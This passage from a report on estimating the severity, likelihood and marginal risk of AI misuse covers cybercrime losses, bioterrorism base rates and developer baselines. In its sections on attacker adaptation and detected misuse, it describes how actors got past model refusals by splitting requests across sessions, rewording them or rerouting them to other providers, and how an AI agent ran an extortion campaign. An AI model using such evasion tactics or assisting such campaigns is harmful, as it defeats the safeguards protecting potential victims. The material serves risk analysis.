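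Under both laws, the risk must be "foreseeable and material", but neither gives a probability, so it is unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough. The figures are therefore severity levels, and a developer would have to add a likelihood to turn them into a risk threshold.

They also apply to a single incident, so a developer can't compare them directly with a yearly total. Suppose a model added 50,000 invoice frauds a year at $40,000 each. The total would be $2 billion, twice the statutory figure, but each fraud would be far below it. The earlier example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $4 billion loss, has an expected harm of only $4 million a year, but the incident itself would be four times the statutory figure.

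To make the comparison, the developer needs to know how often single incidents of each size occur, which it can't learn from a yearly total. It also needs to know what counts as one incident, and neither law defines this. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, cost $10 billion by the high estimate that Lukosiute and colleagues cite. That is well over the $1 billion limit if the whole outbreak is one incident, but if each infected company counts separately, probably none of them reaches the limit.

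*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats yearly estimates of total cybercrime damage as a rough guide to scale, because they include spending on defence, which is not property damage from an incident.

### Why estimates of cybercrime damage differ so much

Estimates of the harm done by cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, even though this should be among the easier harms to measure. Cybercrime has millions of victims, and many of them report their losses.

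People and businesses, mostly in the United States, reported losses of $16.6 billion for 2024 and $20.9 billion for 2025 to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, according to the bureau's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The figures mainly cover money that went to criminals. Only about 256,000 of the nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024 involved a loss.

Ransomware is an example of how much harm this method can miss. The FBI received about 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of $32 million, or roughly $9,000 per complaint. The reported losses usually leave out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of hiring outsiders to repair the damage. Some victims report no amount, and the FBI describes the resulting loss rate as artificially low.

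Lukosiute and colleagues estimated the worldwide damage, both reported and unreported, at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total consists of about $200 billion in losses to individuals, another $200 billion in losses and recovery spending by businesses and institutions, and $100 billion in spending on prevention. They did not count stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations.

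The business figure began with a British government survey. In it, 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost files. The worst incident cost the affected firms £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures gives about $730 per business, including those that lost nothing. The researchers then multiplied by:

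- 3, to allow for incidents other than the worst;
- 1.4 million, the number of British businesses with employees;
- 1.8, to add the public sector;
- 32, to go from the British economy to the world's.

The result is about $180 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

The factor of 3 is the researchers' own judgement, and changing it could alter the result by a factor of 20. The result would be about $60 billion if the worst incident were a firm's only cost, and $1.2 trillion if all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on an average affected firm were as bad as the worst one. The researchers think the truth is nearer the low end, which seems right, since most attacks do little damage.

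The figure for individuals has a similar weak point. It comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, which covered six kinds of cybercrime and found an average loss of $49 per person. The researchers had to estimate what share of all cybercrime against individuals those six kinds represent. With a share of 30%, the calculation gives about $200 billion worldwide. But they report that the share had fallen to 14% by 2024, as investment and cryptocurrency scams grew. Using 14% instead gives about $440 billion.

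The figures from the FBI and from Lukosiute and colleagues can both be right because they count different things. The head of the FBI's complaint centre estimated that only 10% to 12% of American victims filed complaints in 2016. If 10% of American losses are reported to the FBI and the rest of the world loses money in proportion to its economy, the FBI's $16.6 billion implies global losses of about $630 billion. If 90% are reported, the global total is about $70 billion.

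Other published figures also depend heavily on definitions. UNICRI's *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the UN's crime and justice research institute, cites an estimate that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. Cybercrime Magazine's *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) reports that the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures predicted $10.5 trillion in cybercrime damage for 2025. That total includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and harm to reputations. It comes from repeatedly raising an earlier figure of $3 trillion for 2015, so it is poor evidence of what happened in 2025.

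For a developer, the width of the interval matters more than the central estimate. An additional $1 billion a year would add 0.2% to a total of $500 billion, too little for anyone to notice. Even after the harm had occurred, a developer would have to look for the model's effect in narrower evidence, such as malware that AI had written or changes in how many people fraud gangs employ. There are no complaints or victim surveys from which to estimate the harm of a biological attack that nobody has yet carried out.

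### When a few events do most of the harm

Harm from attacks can follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore, and a handful of them can account for most of the total. An average can therefore be less informative for harm than for human height, where the tallest person is only slightly taller than the next tallest.

Terrorism is a well-studied example. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest event in the data that Clauset and Woodard (2013) analysed in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*. They fitted heavy-tailed distributions to worldwide attacks since 1968 and estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one event of that size over the period. The attacks were therefore unusual, but not wildly out of line with the smaller ones.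 The range is wide even though the estimate is based on thousands of recorded events.

Epidemics have a still heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 major epidemics from the past 2,500 years and concluded that the average death toll is an unreliable guide to future ones. Natural epidemics and deliberate attacks have different causes, so these figures do not transfer directly to attacks. But the reason death tolls vary so widely also applies to attacks, because a disease that passes from person to person can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped.

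The hypothetical outbreak attack shows how relying on past records can mislead an analyst. About ten such attacks would succeed over a century, and each would have a 99% chance of killing ten people. If all ten did, an analyst with perfect records would report an expected harm of one death a year. The true figure is about 501 deaths a year, because nearly all the expected harm comes from a much deadlier outbreak that hasn't happened yet. To correct the error, the analyst would have to reason about how an outbreak could spread and include that larger outbreak in the estimate.

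Surveys of cybercrime have a milder version of the problem. The British survey had cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, defined as those with 250 or more employees, but some British companies employ over 100,000 people. If losses grow with size, as Lukosiute and colleagues think likely, the average could depend on whether the sample happened to include one of these very large companies.

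So far, ordinary incidents seem to account for most of the damage from cybercrime. Even WannaCry, at $10 billion, would be only 2% of the total in a year with $500 billion in damage. A developer can learn a lot about fraud from typical losses, but the typical case is almost useless for estimating the expected harm from a contagious weapon. For such a weapon, the developer should report the whole range of outcomes, with a probability for each part.

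### How defences change severity

The same attack can do very different amounts of harm depending on what happens afterwards. Treatment, backups and the recovery of stolen money reduce severity, while defences that stop an attempt, such as a supplier's refusal to sell a dangerous material, reduce likelihood.

In some domestic cases of business email fraud, the FBI can freeze or recover roughly 70% of the money if the victim reports the fraud quickly. If that applied to every invoice fraud in the earlier example, the net loss per fraud would fall from $40,000 to $12,000. The 200 frauds the model added would then cost $2.4 million a year instead of $8 million, with no change in the model or the number of attempts.

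Medical countermeasures can have a much larger effect when they reduce transmission. Suppose an attack infects 100 people and each infected person passes the disease to 0.9 others on average. Successive rounds of infection produce 100, 90, 81 and so on, for a total of 1,000 cases. If vaccination and isolation reduce 0.9 to 0.5, the total is only 200. If the figure is 1.1, each round is larger than the last, and the outbreak grows until immunity or some further measure stops it. A treatment that halves the death rate therefore halves the deaths, while a measure that lowers transmission from 1.1 to 0.9 may prevent nearly all the harm.

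A severity estimate for a contagious disease should state which countermeasures it assumes, how soon they would arrive and who would get them. A vaccine that takes a year to make is of little use in the first months of an outbreak. Defences against cyberattacks are also uneven, because large companies and rich countries do most of the spending, so an estimate based on an attack on a well-protected bank would be too low for a rural hospital.

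Most of these defences are outside the developer's control. NIST suggests that governments can make society more resilient to misuse, which would reduce severity for every model. But if a health agency loses its laboratories or vaccine stocks, severity rises and a developer's earlier estimate becomes too low, even though the model has not changed.

### Whether catastrophes should count for more

The hospital attacks and the pandemic attack both have an expected harm of 100 deaths a year. Many people would still put more effort into preventing the pandemic. Analysts can build that preference into the calculation, for example by counting an event that kills N people as N^k, where k is greater than 1. The hospital attacks still score 100, but the pandemic attack scores about 400 with k at 1.1 and 100,000 with k at 1.5.

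One reason to give extra weight to a million deaths at once is that they cause harm beyond the deaths themselves. Hospitals fill up, so people die of unrelated conditions, and food supplies or governments may fail. A society can also learn from frequent small harms and correct its mistakes, but a catastrophe may leave no chance to do so. Human extinction, the most extreme case, would also prevent every later generation from existing. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of people for this reason. His argument applies to an attack that kills a million people only if the attack could lead to something much larger.

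Uncertainty is another reason for caution. Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with safety margins and favour erring "on the side of safety" when data are scarce. If a developer underestimates invoice fraud, it can tighten its safeguards the following year, but it may not find out that it underestimated a pandemic attack until the attack happens.

The main objection is that each victim loses as much in a small event as in a large one. Suppose that k is 1.5 and a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. One would stop all the hospital attacks, saving 100 expected lives a year and cutting the total by 100 points. The other would reduce the chance of the pandemic attack by 1%, saving one expected life a year but cutting the total by 1,000 points. The second safeguard scores better under the formula even though it would save 99 fewer expected lives a year, a result few people would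 accept if they saw it stated plainly.

Extra weight also magnifies the least reliable numbers. If the yearly chance of the pandemic attack is really one in a million, its expected harm is one death, and a large multiplier mostly amplifies a guess. Extra weight can also draw attention away from harm that is already happening. Raman and colleagues warn that a narrow focus on advanced capabilities sidelines current hazards, and Lukosiute and colleagues suggest that damage that builds up through many small crimes may be overlooked.

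Much of the disagreement comes from what the severity estimate leaves out. If failing hospitals would cause another 500,000 deaths, the analyst should add them, which raises the pandemic attack's expected harm to 150 deaths a year. Adding them is better than applying a general multiplier because critics can check the 500,000 figure. Applying a multiplier for the same deaths as well would count them twice. Even when the estimate includes every consequence, some people will want to give the worst outcomes extra weight because they think society should do more to avoid them. That is a value judgement, and a developer that makes it should publish the weight alongside the unweighted figures.

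## Likelihood: how often misuse is attempted and succeeds

The likelihood of a misuse is easiest to estimate by multiplying the number of actors who try it, the number of attempts each makes in a year, and the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the invoice-fraud example, the 10,000 attempts before the model's release might come from 400 groups that each send 25 false invoices a year, and the 15,000 attempts afterwards from 500 groups that each send 30.

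Splitting the total shows where the increase comes from and which factor each safeguard could change. Extra groups and attempts alone would have raised the number of successful frauds from 100 to 150, and the doubled success rate accounts for the rest of the rise to 300. Banning accounts reduces the number of groups, capping usage reduces the attempts per group, and refusing to write the invoices lowers the chance of success.

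For rare attacks, the expected number per year is a small fraction. The pandemic attack in the severity table had a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. That could mean one group tries every year with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, or one group tries once a century with a 1-in-100 chance. If groups try every year, police have someone to catch and investigators can study the failures, but if they try once a century, there is almost nothing to observe before an attack succeeds.

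The three numbers also affect one another. A fraud that yields $40,000 once in a hundred attempts brings in $400 per attempt on average, so a swindler who can make $500 from the same effort elsewhere will not try it. If the success rate rises to two in a hundred, the average becomes $800, and the same swindler will try it. A developer that raises its estimate of the success rate but leaves the number of attempts unchanged will probably underestimate the risk.

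How many actors try also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier on the harm that AI adds. It is 1 for a model anyone can reach through a public interface, lower for one restricted to trusted customers, and possibly higher for one with downloadable weights, since users can remove its safeguards. They chose these values for illustration. A single multiplier is rather crude, because restrictions that keep out an amateur may hardly slow an intelligence service that can steal a customer's password.

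Some influences have nothing to do with the model. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that an increase in wars not fought between great powers would probably raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, though the uncertainty is particularly large for biological attacks. A war could therefore make a developer's estimate out of date even if the model stayed the same.

### Chains of steps and alternative routes

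When every step of an attack must succeed, the chance of completing it is the product of each step's chance of success, given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Five steps at 50% each give about 3%. Raising each step to 70% gives about 17%, so a moderate improvement at every step makes the whole attack more than five times as likely to succeed. But if one of the five steps has a 1% chance and the model does not help with it, the attack's chance of success cannot exceed 1%, however easy the other four become.

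An attacker's chance of completing a long chain of steps depends heavily on how reliably they pass each one. Anterola and colleagues base their evidence about cyber capability on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With one try at each step, an attacker who passed each step 90% of the time would finish about 3% of attacks, and one who passed 98% of the time would finish about 52%. Every run starts with the same way into the network so that the results are comparable. The score therefore leaves out the chance of getting in, which a developer would have to estimate separately.

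Some steps have alternative routes, and the attacker needs only one of them to work. If two routes are independent and have chances p and q of working, the chance of passing the step is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). For example, an attacker who has a 30% chance of getting into a network through a deceptive email and a 20% chance through a software flaw has a 44% chance if they try both. Adding the two chances would give 50%, which double-counts the cases where both routes would have worked.

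The same formula covers retries. An attacker who gets two independent tries at a 50% step has a 75% chance of passing it, and a 24% chance of passing five such steps, compared with 3% with one try at each. Easy retries are one reason that fraud and cybercrime are profitable even when most attempts fail. They are much less useful to someone whose first failed attempt to buy a dangerous material alerts the police. They also don't help an attacker who failed for lack of skill and is likely to fail again for the same reason.

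Developers can measure only some of these chances. NIST points out that organisations may be unable to reproduce the time, resources and niche expertise of a malicious actor, and that imitating one realistically may be too dangerous or unethical. Where developers cannot measure a chance, they have to rely on substitutes such as past cases or specialists' judgement.

### When the steps are not independent

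Suppose that half the actors are skilled and pass each of five steps 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and pass each step 10% of the time. The average chance per step is 50%. An analyst who multiplies the five averages together gets 3%, but the true chance that a randomly chosen actor completes all five steps is about 30%.

Most unskilled actors don't get past the first step, so it is a mistake to assume that the same mix of people attempts every step.

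| Step | Skilled share of those who reach it | Share of them who pass | Share of all starters still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% | 37% |
| 4 | Nearly 100% | 90% | 33% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 90% | 30% |

Multiplying is still correct if the analyst uses the figures in the third column. Anterola and colleagues define their step probabilities this way, as the chance of success at each step given success at the earlier ones. But they do not vary the figures by type of actor, and they acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages. If someone fills in such a model with averages over a mixed group of attackers, the result will be too low.

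Dependence can also mean that multiplying the averages gives too high a figure. For example, a clumsy break-in may alert the defenders and make every later step harder, and money spent on premises is no longer available for equipment.

One remedy is to write a separate profile for each type of actor and add the results. Another is to use a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each variable depends on the values of the variables linked to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks for cyber risk and illustrates them with phishing. In the five-step example, the network would contain a variable for skill, linked to every step. The analyst would then need ten step probabilities instead of five, plus the share of actors who are skilled.

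The mix of actors also determines how much a model's help matters. If a model raises unskilled actors' chance of success at each step from 10% to 50%, their chance of completing the attack rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 3%. If there are equal numbers of skilled and unskilled actors, the average chance of success across all actors rises only from 30% to 31%. If there are 1,000 unskilled actors and one skilled actor, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.6 to about 32. The danger of helping unskilled actors therefore depends heavily on how many of them would try, which no test of the model can measure.

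### Estimating a rate from no events

For many of the worst profiles, there are no past successes to count. Suppose a type of attack has not happened in 30 years. If such attacks occurred independently at an average rate of 0.1 a year, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 years. Statisticians therefore give 0.1 a year as the 95% upper bound on the rate. For any period without an event, dividing three by the number of years gives approximately this bound.

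An upper bound of 0.1 attacks per year is weak reassurance, because it allows for an attack every ten years on average. An analyst would need 30,000 years without an attack to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000 per year, the figure for the pandemic attack.

To get a best estimate rather than a bound, an analyst has to combine the record with a starting assumption about which rates are plausible. Two standard assumptions give average rates of about one attack every 30 years and one every 60 years from the same empty record, so the choice of assumption alone can double the estimate.

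All of this holds only if conditions stay the same. If a new model changed them a year ago, only the past year counts, because attackers did not have the model in the other 29. One year without an attack gives an upper bound of three attacks a year.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (*Dark Speculation*, 2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They propose that analysts systematically write and refine catastrophic scenarios before anyone assigns probabilities to them. This should help analysts anticipate attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but a vivid scenario doesn't show how often such an attack will happen, and people may well overestimate the likelihood of scenarios they wrote themselves.

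### What past chemical and biological attacks show

Groups and individuals outside governments have carried out so few notable chemical and biological attacks that each case has a large effect on any estimate.

In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. They wanted to keep voters at home during a county election.

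The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about 20 people and injuring thousands. The cult wanted to kill large numbers of people, and it had trained scientists, ample money and several years. It also tried biological weapons repeatedly, but as far as anyone knows, those attempts killed nobody.

In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from.

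The perpetrators in these cases had aims too different for an average success rate across all "biological attackers" to describe any of them. The Oregon group used a biological agent without trying to kill, and the sender of the first anthrax letters told readers to take penicillin, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

The failures are more informative, although there are few of them. Aum Shinrikyo's biological work suggests that money and scientific degrees do not make up for a lack of hands-on experience with the specific task. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, one insider with that experience did more harm with a biological agent than the whole cult. Aum's failed releases should not count as several independent trials, since the same people probably repeated the same mistakes.

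The record of past attempts may be incomplete. When Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained of a smell, but the authorities learned what it was only after they arrested cult members for the subway attack. If Aum had stopped after the anthrax release, the attempt might never have entered any database. Other failed attempts may also have gone unrecorded, in which case misuse is attempted more often, and succeeds at a lower rate, than the record suggests.

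In the 42 years since the Oregon poisonings, no biological attack by a non-state group is known to have killed more than 50 people. This puts the upper bound on the rate of such attacks at about 0.07 a year, or one every 14 years. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events to estimate the chance that an attack by a lone individual causes an epidemic. Its estimate for the present is much lower, at 0.15% a year. In one scenario, AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The chance then rises to 1.0% a year, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

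We cannot tell from history which of the two rates is right, because a decade without such an epidemic is likely at either one. The chance is 98.5% at 0.15% a year and still 90% at 1.0%, the rate in the AI scenario.

### Why intent is hard to read

A developer can see what users ask for but usually has to guess why. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases, found over eight months, in which scientists used Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. One involved a grant application for research into making a virus spread more easily. The application suggested civilians were responsible for the project, but a military institute was to carry it out. The same work might also lead to a better vaccine, and Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

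The company argues that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, because capable ones make their requests look innocent. Researchers working for a capable actor may not know the purpose of their own work. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An analyst who interviewed them all would still have badly underestimated how many were working on weapons.

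Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The number that were attempts at misuse could reasonably be none or several, depending on how one judges their purpose.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. They added the scores for the actor, the model's contribution and the impact instead of multiplying them. Multiplying would give a score of zero to a user who accidentally produced a dangerous self-spreading program, because the user had no bad intent, even though the program would be just as dangerous. Adding the scores makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate. But, as Guru and colleagues explain, the total does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so a developer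 can't use it as a likelihood.

Researchers also disagree about the intentions of terrorist groups. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge found more worrying evidence in Nigeria, in 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. Both of the group's main factions were using AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and reviews of past missions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Former members recall in Juelich's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that this began years ago.

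Her interviews are good evidence that a violent group wants this help and routinely uses it. They don't show how many attacks would have failed without it, and 27 people who left one organisation cannot represent terrorists in general. But an analyst who had assumed that such groups mostly make propaganda should raise their estimate of how often misuse is attempted.

### How attackers and defenders adapt

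A defence that works in a test may work less well once attackers have studied it. In Anthropic's 2026 report, Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests from one Iranian actor, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces over several sessions. Even without splitting the work, an actor could get past a 90% refusal rate by trying repeatedly. If each rewording had an independent 10% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success.

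Another actor, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. If a product detected it, the agents rebuilt the malware until it evaded detection. A success rate that defenders measure could therefore be wrong within months.

Attackers also switch to other developers' models. After Anthropic banned a platform that resold Claude access to researchers in countries Anthropic does not serve, the operator returned within days. The operator also rerouted biology questions that Claude would refuse, sending them to more permissive models from other companies. If a developer bans 100 fraud groups and 80 of them switch to an equally helpful rival, the developer will count 100 fewer groups, but the number worldwide will have fallen by at most 20.

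Defenders adapt too, so the chance that a kind of attack will succeed can fall quickly. On 11 September 2001, hijackers took over four aircraft and flew three of them into buildings. Passengers on the fourth learned by telephone what had happened to the others. They fought back little more than an hour after the first plane hit, and their plane crashed in a field.

### Misuse that developers have found

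In 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations and extort money from them within about a month. The AI scanned thousands of entry points, broke into networks, took the data and wrote a tailored ransom note for each victim. The ransom demands went as high as $500,000, according to Jackson and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's own account of the case.

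The case shows that one unskilled person can now carry out a whole chain of steps, but it does not give a single success rate, because the rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attempt means testing one point of entry, there were thousands of attempts and well under 1% succeeded. If it means choosing a victim and trying to extort money from it, nobody has published how many attempts failed or how many victims paid. An analyst has to define an attempt first, then use that definition to estimate both the number of attempts and the share that succeed.

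Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. This is closer to a usable success rate, but it is very imprecise. If the handful was four, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 31%.

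The newest cases, which Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026, are more varied. The Russian actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A criminal linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A Chinese studio used more than 4,700 invented personas on its dating apps to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. In Yemen, a group developing guided weapons used Claude to write software and test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to explain the failure.

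Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. Except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities, the cases involved models somewhat weaker than Fable and Mythos, the company's strongest. They therefore don't show what the same people would do with better models.

Guru and colleagues studied a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so a change in record-keeping could have altered the mix. The 70% increase in the share is evidence that the cases Anthropic finds are becoming more serious, but it doesn't measure how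 much dangerous attempts have increased worldwide.

The sample is more useful for showing which steps people want help with. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a network, and those accounts had higher risk scores on average. A developer writing a threat profile of a network attack could use these figures to check its assumptions about the model's role in each step.

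### Attempts that nobody detects

A developer could estimate total misuse by dividing the number of cases it detects by the fraction it detects, but that fraction depends on how many cases it missed, which it doesn't know. A hundred detected cases would mean 200 in total if the developer catches half, and 2,000 if it catches one in twenty.

A developer could partly solve the problem of undetected misuse by adapting a method ecologists use to count fish. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. The developer could instead compare the accounts found by two separate detection methods. Suppose an automated filter finds 80 abusive accounts, investigators following outside tips find 50, and 20 accounts are on both lists. The filter caught 20 of the investigators' 50, or 40%. If it catches 40% of all abusive accounts, there are 200 in total.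 The two methods together found 110 different accounts, so about 90 remain undetected.

This method works only if being on one list does not make an account more likely to be on the other. Careless users tend to be on both lists and careful ones on neither, so the overlap is too large and the estimated total too small. The same problem arises with the skilled and unskilled attackers, and the users missed are the ones a developer should worry about most.

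The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of actors. One account in Anthropic's 2026 report was a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and one Iranian actor had spread its work over 16 organisations registered with Anthropic. Developers can't see some activity at all. A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

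David Stiefel, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, argues that Anthropic's cases prove some people will try to misuse AI, and that readers should neither dismiss the cases nor overreact to them. That seems right. He is also encouraged that the company detected and disrupted these attempts, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. A company can only describe the attempts it detected, so its report would look much the same whether it had caught nearly all of them or very few.

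The number of detected cases is a minimum for the number of attempts. A developer can use detected cases to raise an estimate above zero or to correct a threat profile that has the wrong actors or steps, but not to set an upper limit. If it finds fewer cases this year than last, the people attempting misuse may simply be more careful.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

Forecasts written down before an event are another way to test beliefs about likelihood. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, makes nine predictions about how the first such attack will happen, whether it is cyber, biological or chemical. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) describe the predictions as falsifiable and add two hypothetical scenarios.

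In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Stephen Casper said that he and his colleagues define a major event by the same casualty and damage figures as California's law. He expects that the attackers in such an event will probably have used either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a poorly safeguarded closed-weight model, which stays on the developer's computers.

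The size of the event will be fairly easy to check. The prediction about the model will be harder to check, because it would be wrong only if the model were closed and had good safeguards, and after a catastrophe almost everyone will say the safeguards were poor. To make the prediction testable, someone would have to define "poorly safeguarded" in advance, for example by how long independent testers need to get around the protections.

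Investigators would also need to establish that AI had enabled the attack. The developer of a closed model may have records of the conversations, but if the attacker ran an open model on their own computer, the records may have been erased or destroyed in the attack. Investigators could then mistake an attack that used an open model for one that used no AI. For that reason alone, the first event officially recognised as AI-enabled might involve a closed model.

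The predictions concern the manner of the first attack, so nobody can score them until an attack occurs, and a developer cannot use them to estimate how likely an attack is in a given year. A forecast of the rate would need a date and a probability, and even that would take a long time to check. If someone forecast a 10% chance each year, five years without an attack would not show that the forecast was wrong, because it implies a 59% chance of that outcome.

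## Marginal risk: what the model adds

Nobody can observe the world as it would have been without a model, so the developer has to estimate the baseline. The invoice-fraud example used an assumed baseline of 100 successful frauds a year. In practice, the baseline depends on which other tools the criminals would have used, and developers disagree about which ones to count.

### Four baselines for the same model

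Suppose the developer still expects 300 successful frauds per year after the release, and refuses to release a model that adds more than 100 per year. It could measure that increase against any of four baselines (all the figures are invented).

| What criminals would have without the new model | Frauds without it | Frauds it adds | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI anywhere in the world | 80 | 220 | No |
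| Search engines | 100 | 200 | No |
| Freely downloadable models | 210 | 90 | Yes |
| All existing models | 270 | 30 | Yes |

The number of victims after the release is the same in every row, but the model looks dangerous in the first row and fairly harmless in the last.

The no-AI baseline shows how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, and Murray and colleagues start their risk models from it. Search engines are the usual comparison in experiments because researchers can give a control group internet access and block AI models. Downloadable models matter because nobody can withdraw them once people have copies. The last baseline, which includes other companies' models, comes closest to what criminals would do if the new model never appeared. The developer must account for those companies' safeguards, though, because a model that refuses most fraudulent requests is less useful to criminals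 than its test scores suggest.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds other possible baselines, including human performance on the same task and the company's own previous model. Comparing a model with a human expert shows whether the model could replace the expert, but a criminal who could never have hired an expert gains far more from the model than a criminal who already employs several.

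Developers often don't make clear which baseline they use to measure marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a mixture of baselines across companies, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that their safety policies don't consistently specify one. Even one company's statements can be hard to compare. In April 2026, Anthropic measured the biological uplift from its Claude Mythos Preview model against the tools available in 2023. In August, it wrote that another model, Fable 5, could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". Read literally, "anywhere else" includes other companies' current models, which are a much harder baseline to exceed than the tools of 2023.

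The baseline matters most when a developer is deciding whether to let people download a model, because the release cannot be reversed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) found that open models at the time added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws but considerably increased the risk from fake sexual images of real people, so a single verdict on open models would have been wrong about one of these misuses. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each open release with existing tools and with closed models, and reports that most evaluations still do not do this systematically.

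### How small increases accumulate

A developer that uses its previous model as the baseline can stay within its limit on added risk indefinitely while the total risk keeps growing. For example, if the limit is 25% and each release adds 20% to the risk of its predecessor, every release stays within the limit.

| Release | Frauds a year | Rise over predecessor | Rise over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
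| Before any release | 100 | | |
| First | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 144 | 20% | 44% |
| Third | 173 | 20% | 73% |
| Fourth | 207 | 20% | 107% |
| Fifth | 249 | 20% | 149% |

Every release passes, yet after five of them the risk is about 2.5 times the original (1.2^5). If the developer had measured each release against the original 100, it would have stopped at the second. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk rises across the whole industry without anyone detecting it.

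The five releases could also come from five companies, each comparing its model with the previous company's. No company would then have added more than 42 frauds, and none would have a record of the whole increase.

The marginal risks of several models can also add up to less than the harm the models cause together. For example, two companies might release equally helpful models in the same week, when either model alone would raise the number of frauds from 100 to 300. Withdrawing one model would leave the number at 300, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the two models together added 200 frauds.

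### Fixed and moving baselines

The best argument for a fixed baseline is that banks, hospitals and health agencies must cope with the total number of attacks, however much each model contributed. If every developer measures from the same starting point, such as the tools of 2023, each release uses up part of the same allowance. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* warns that when the baseline moves, each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a choice between static historical standards and marginal assessments.

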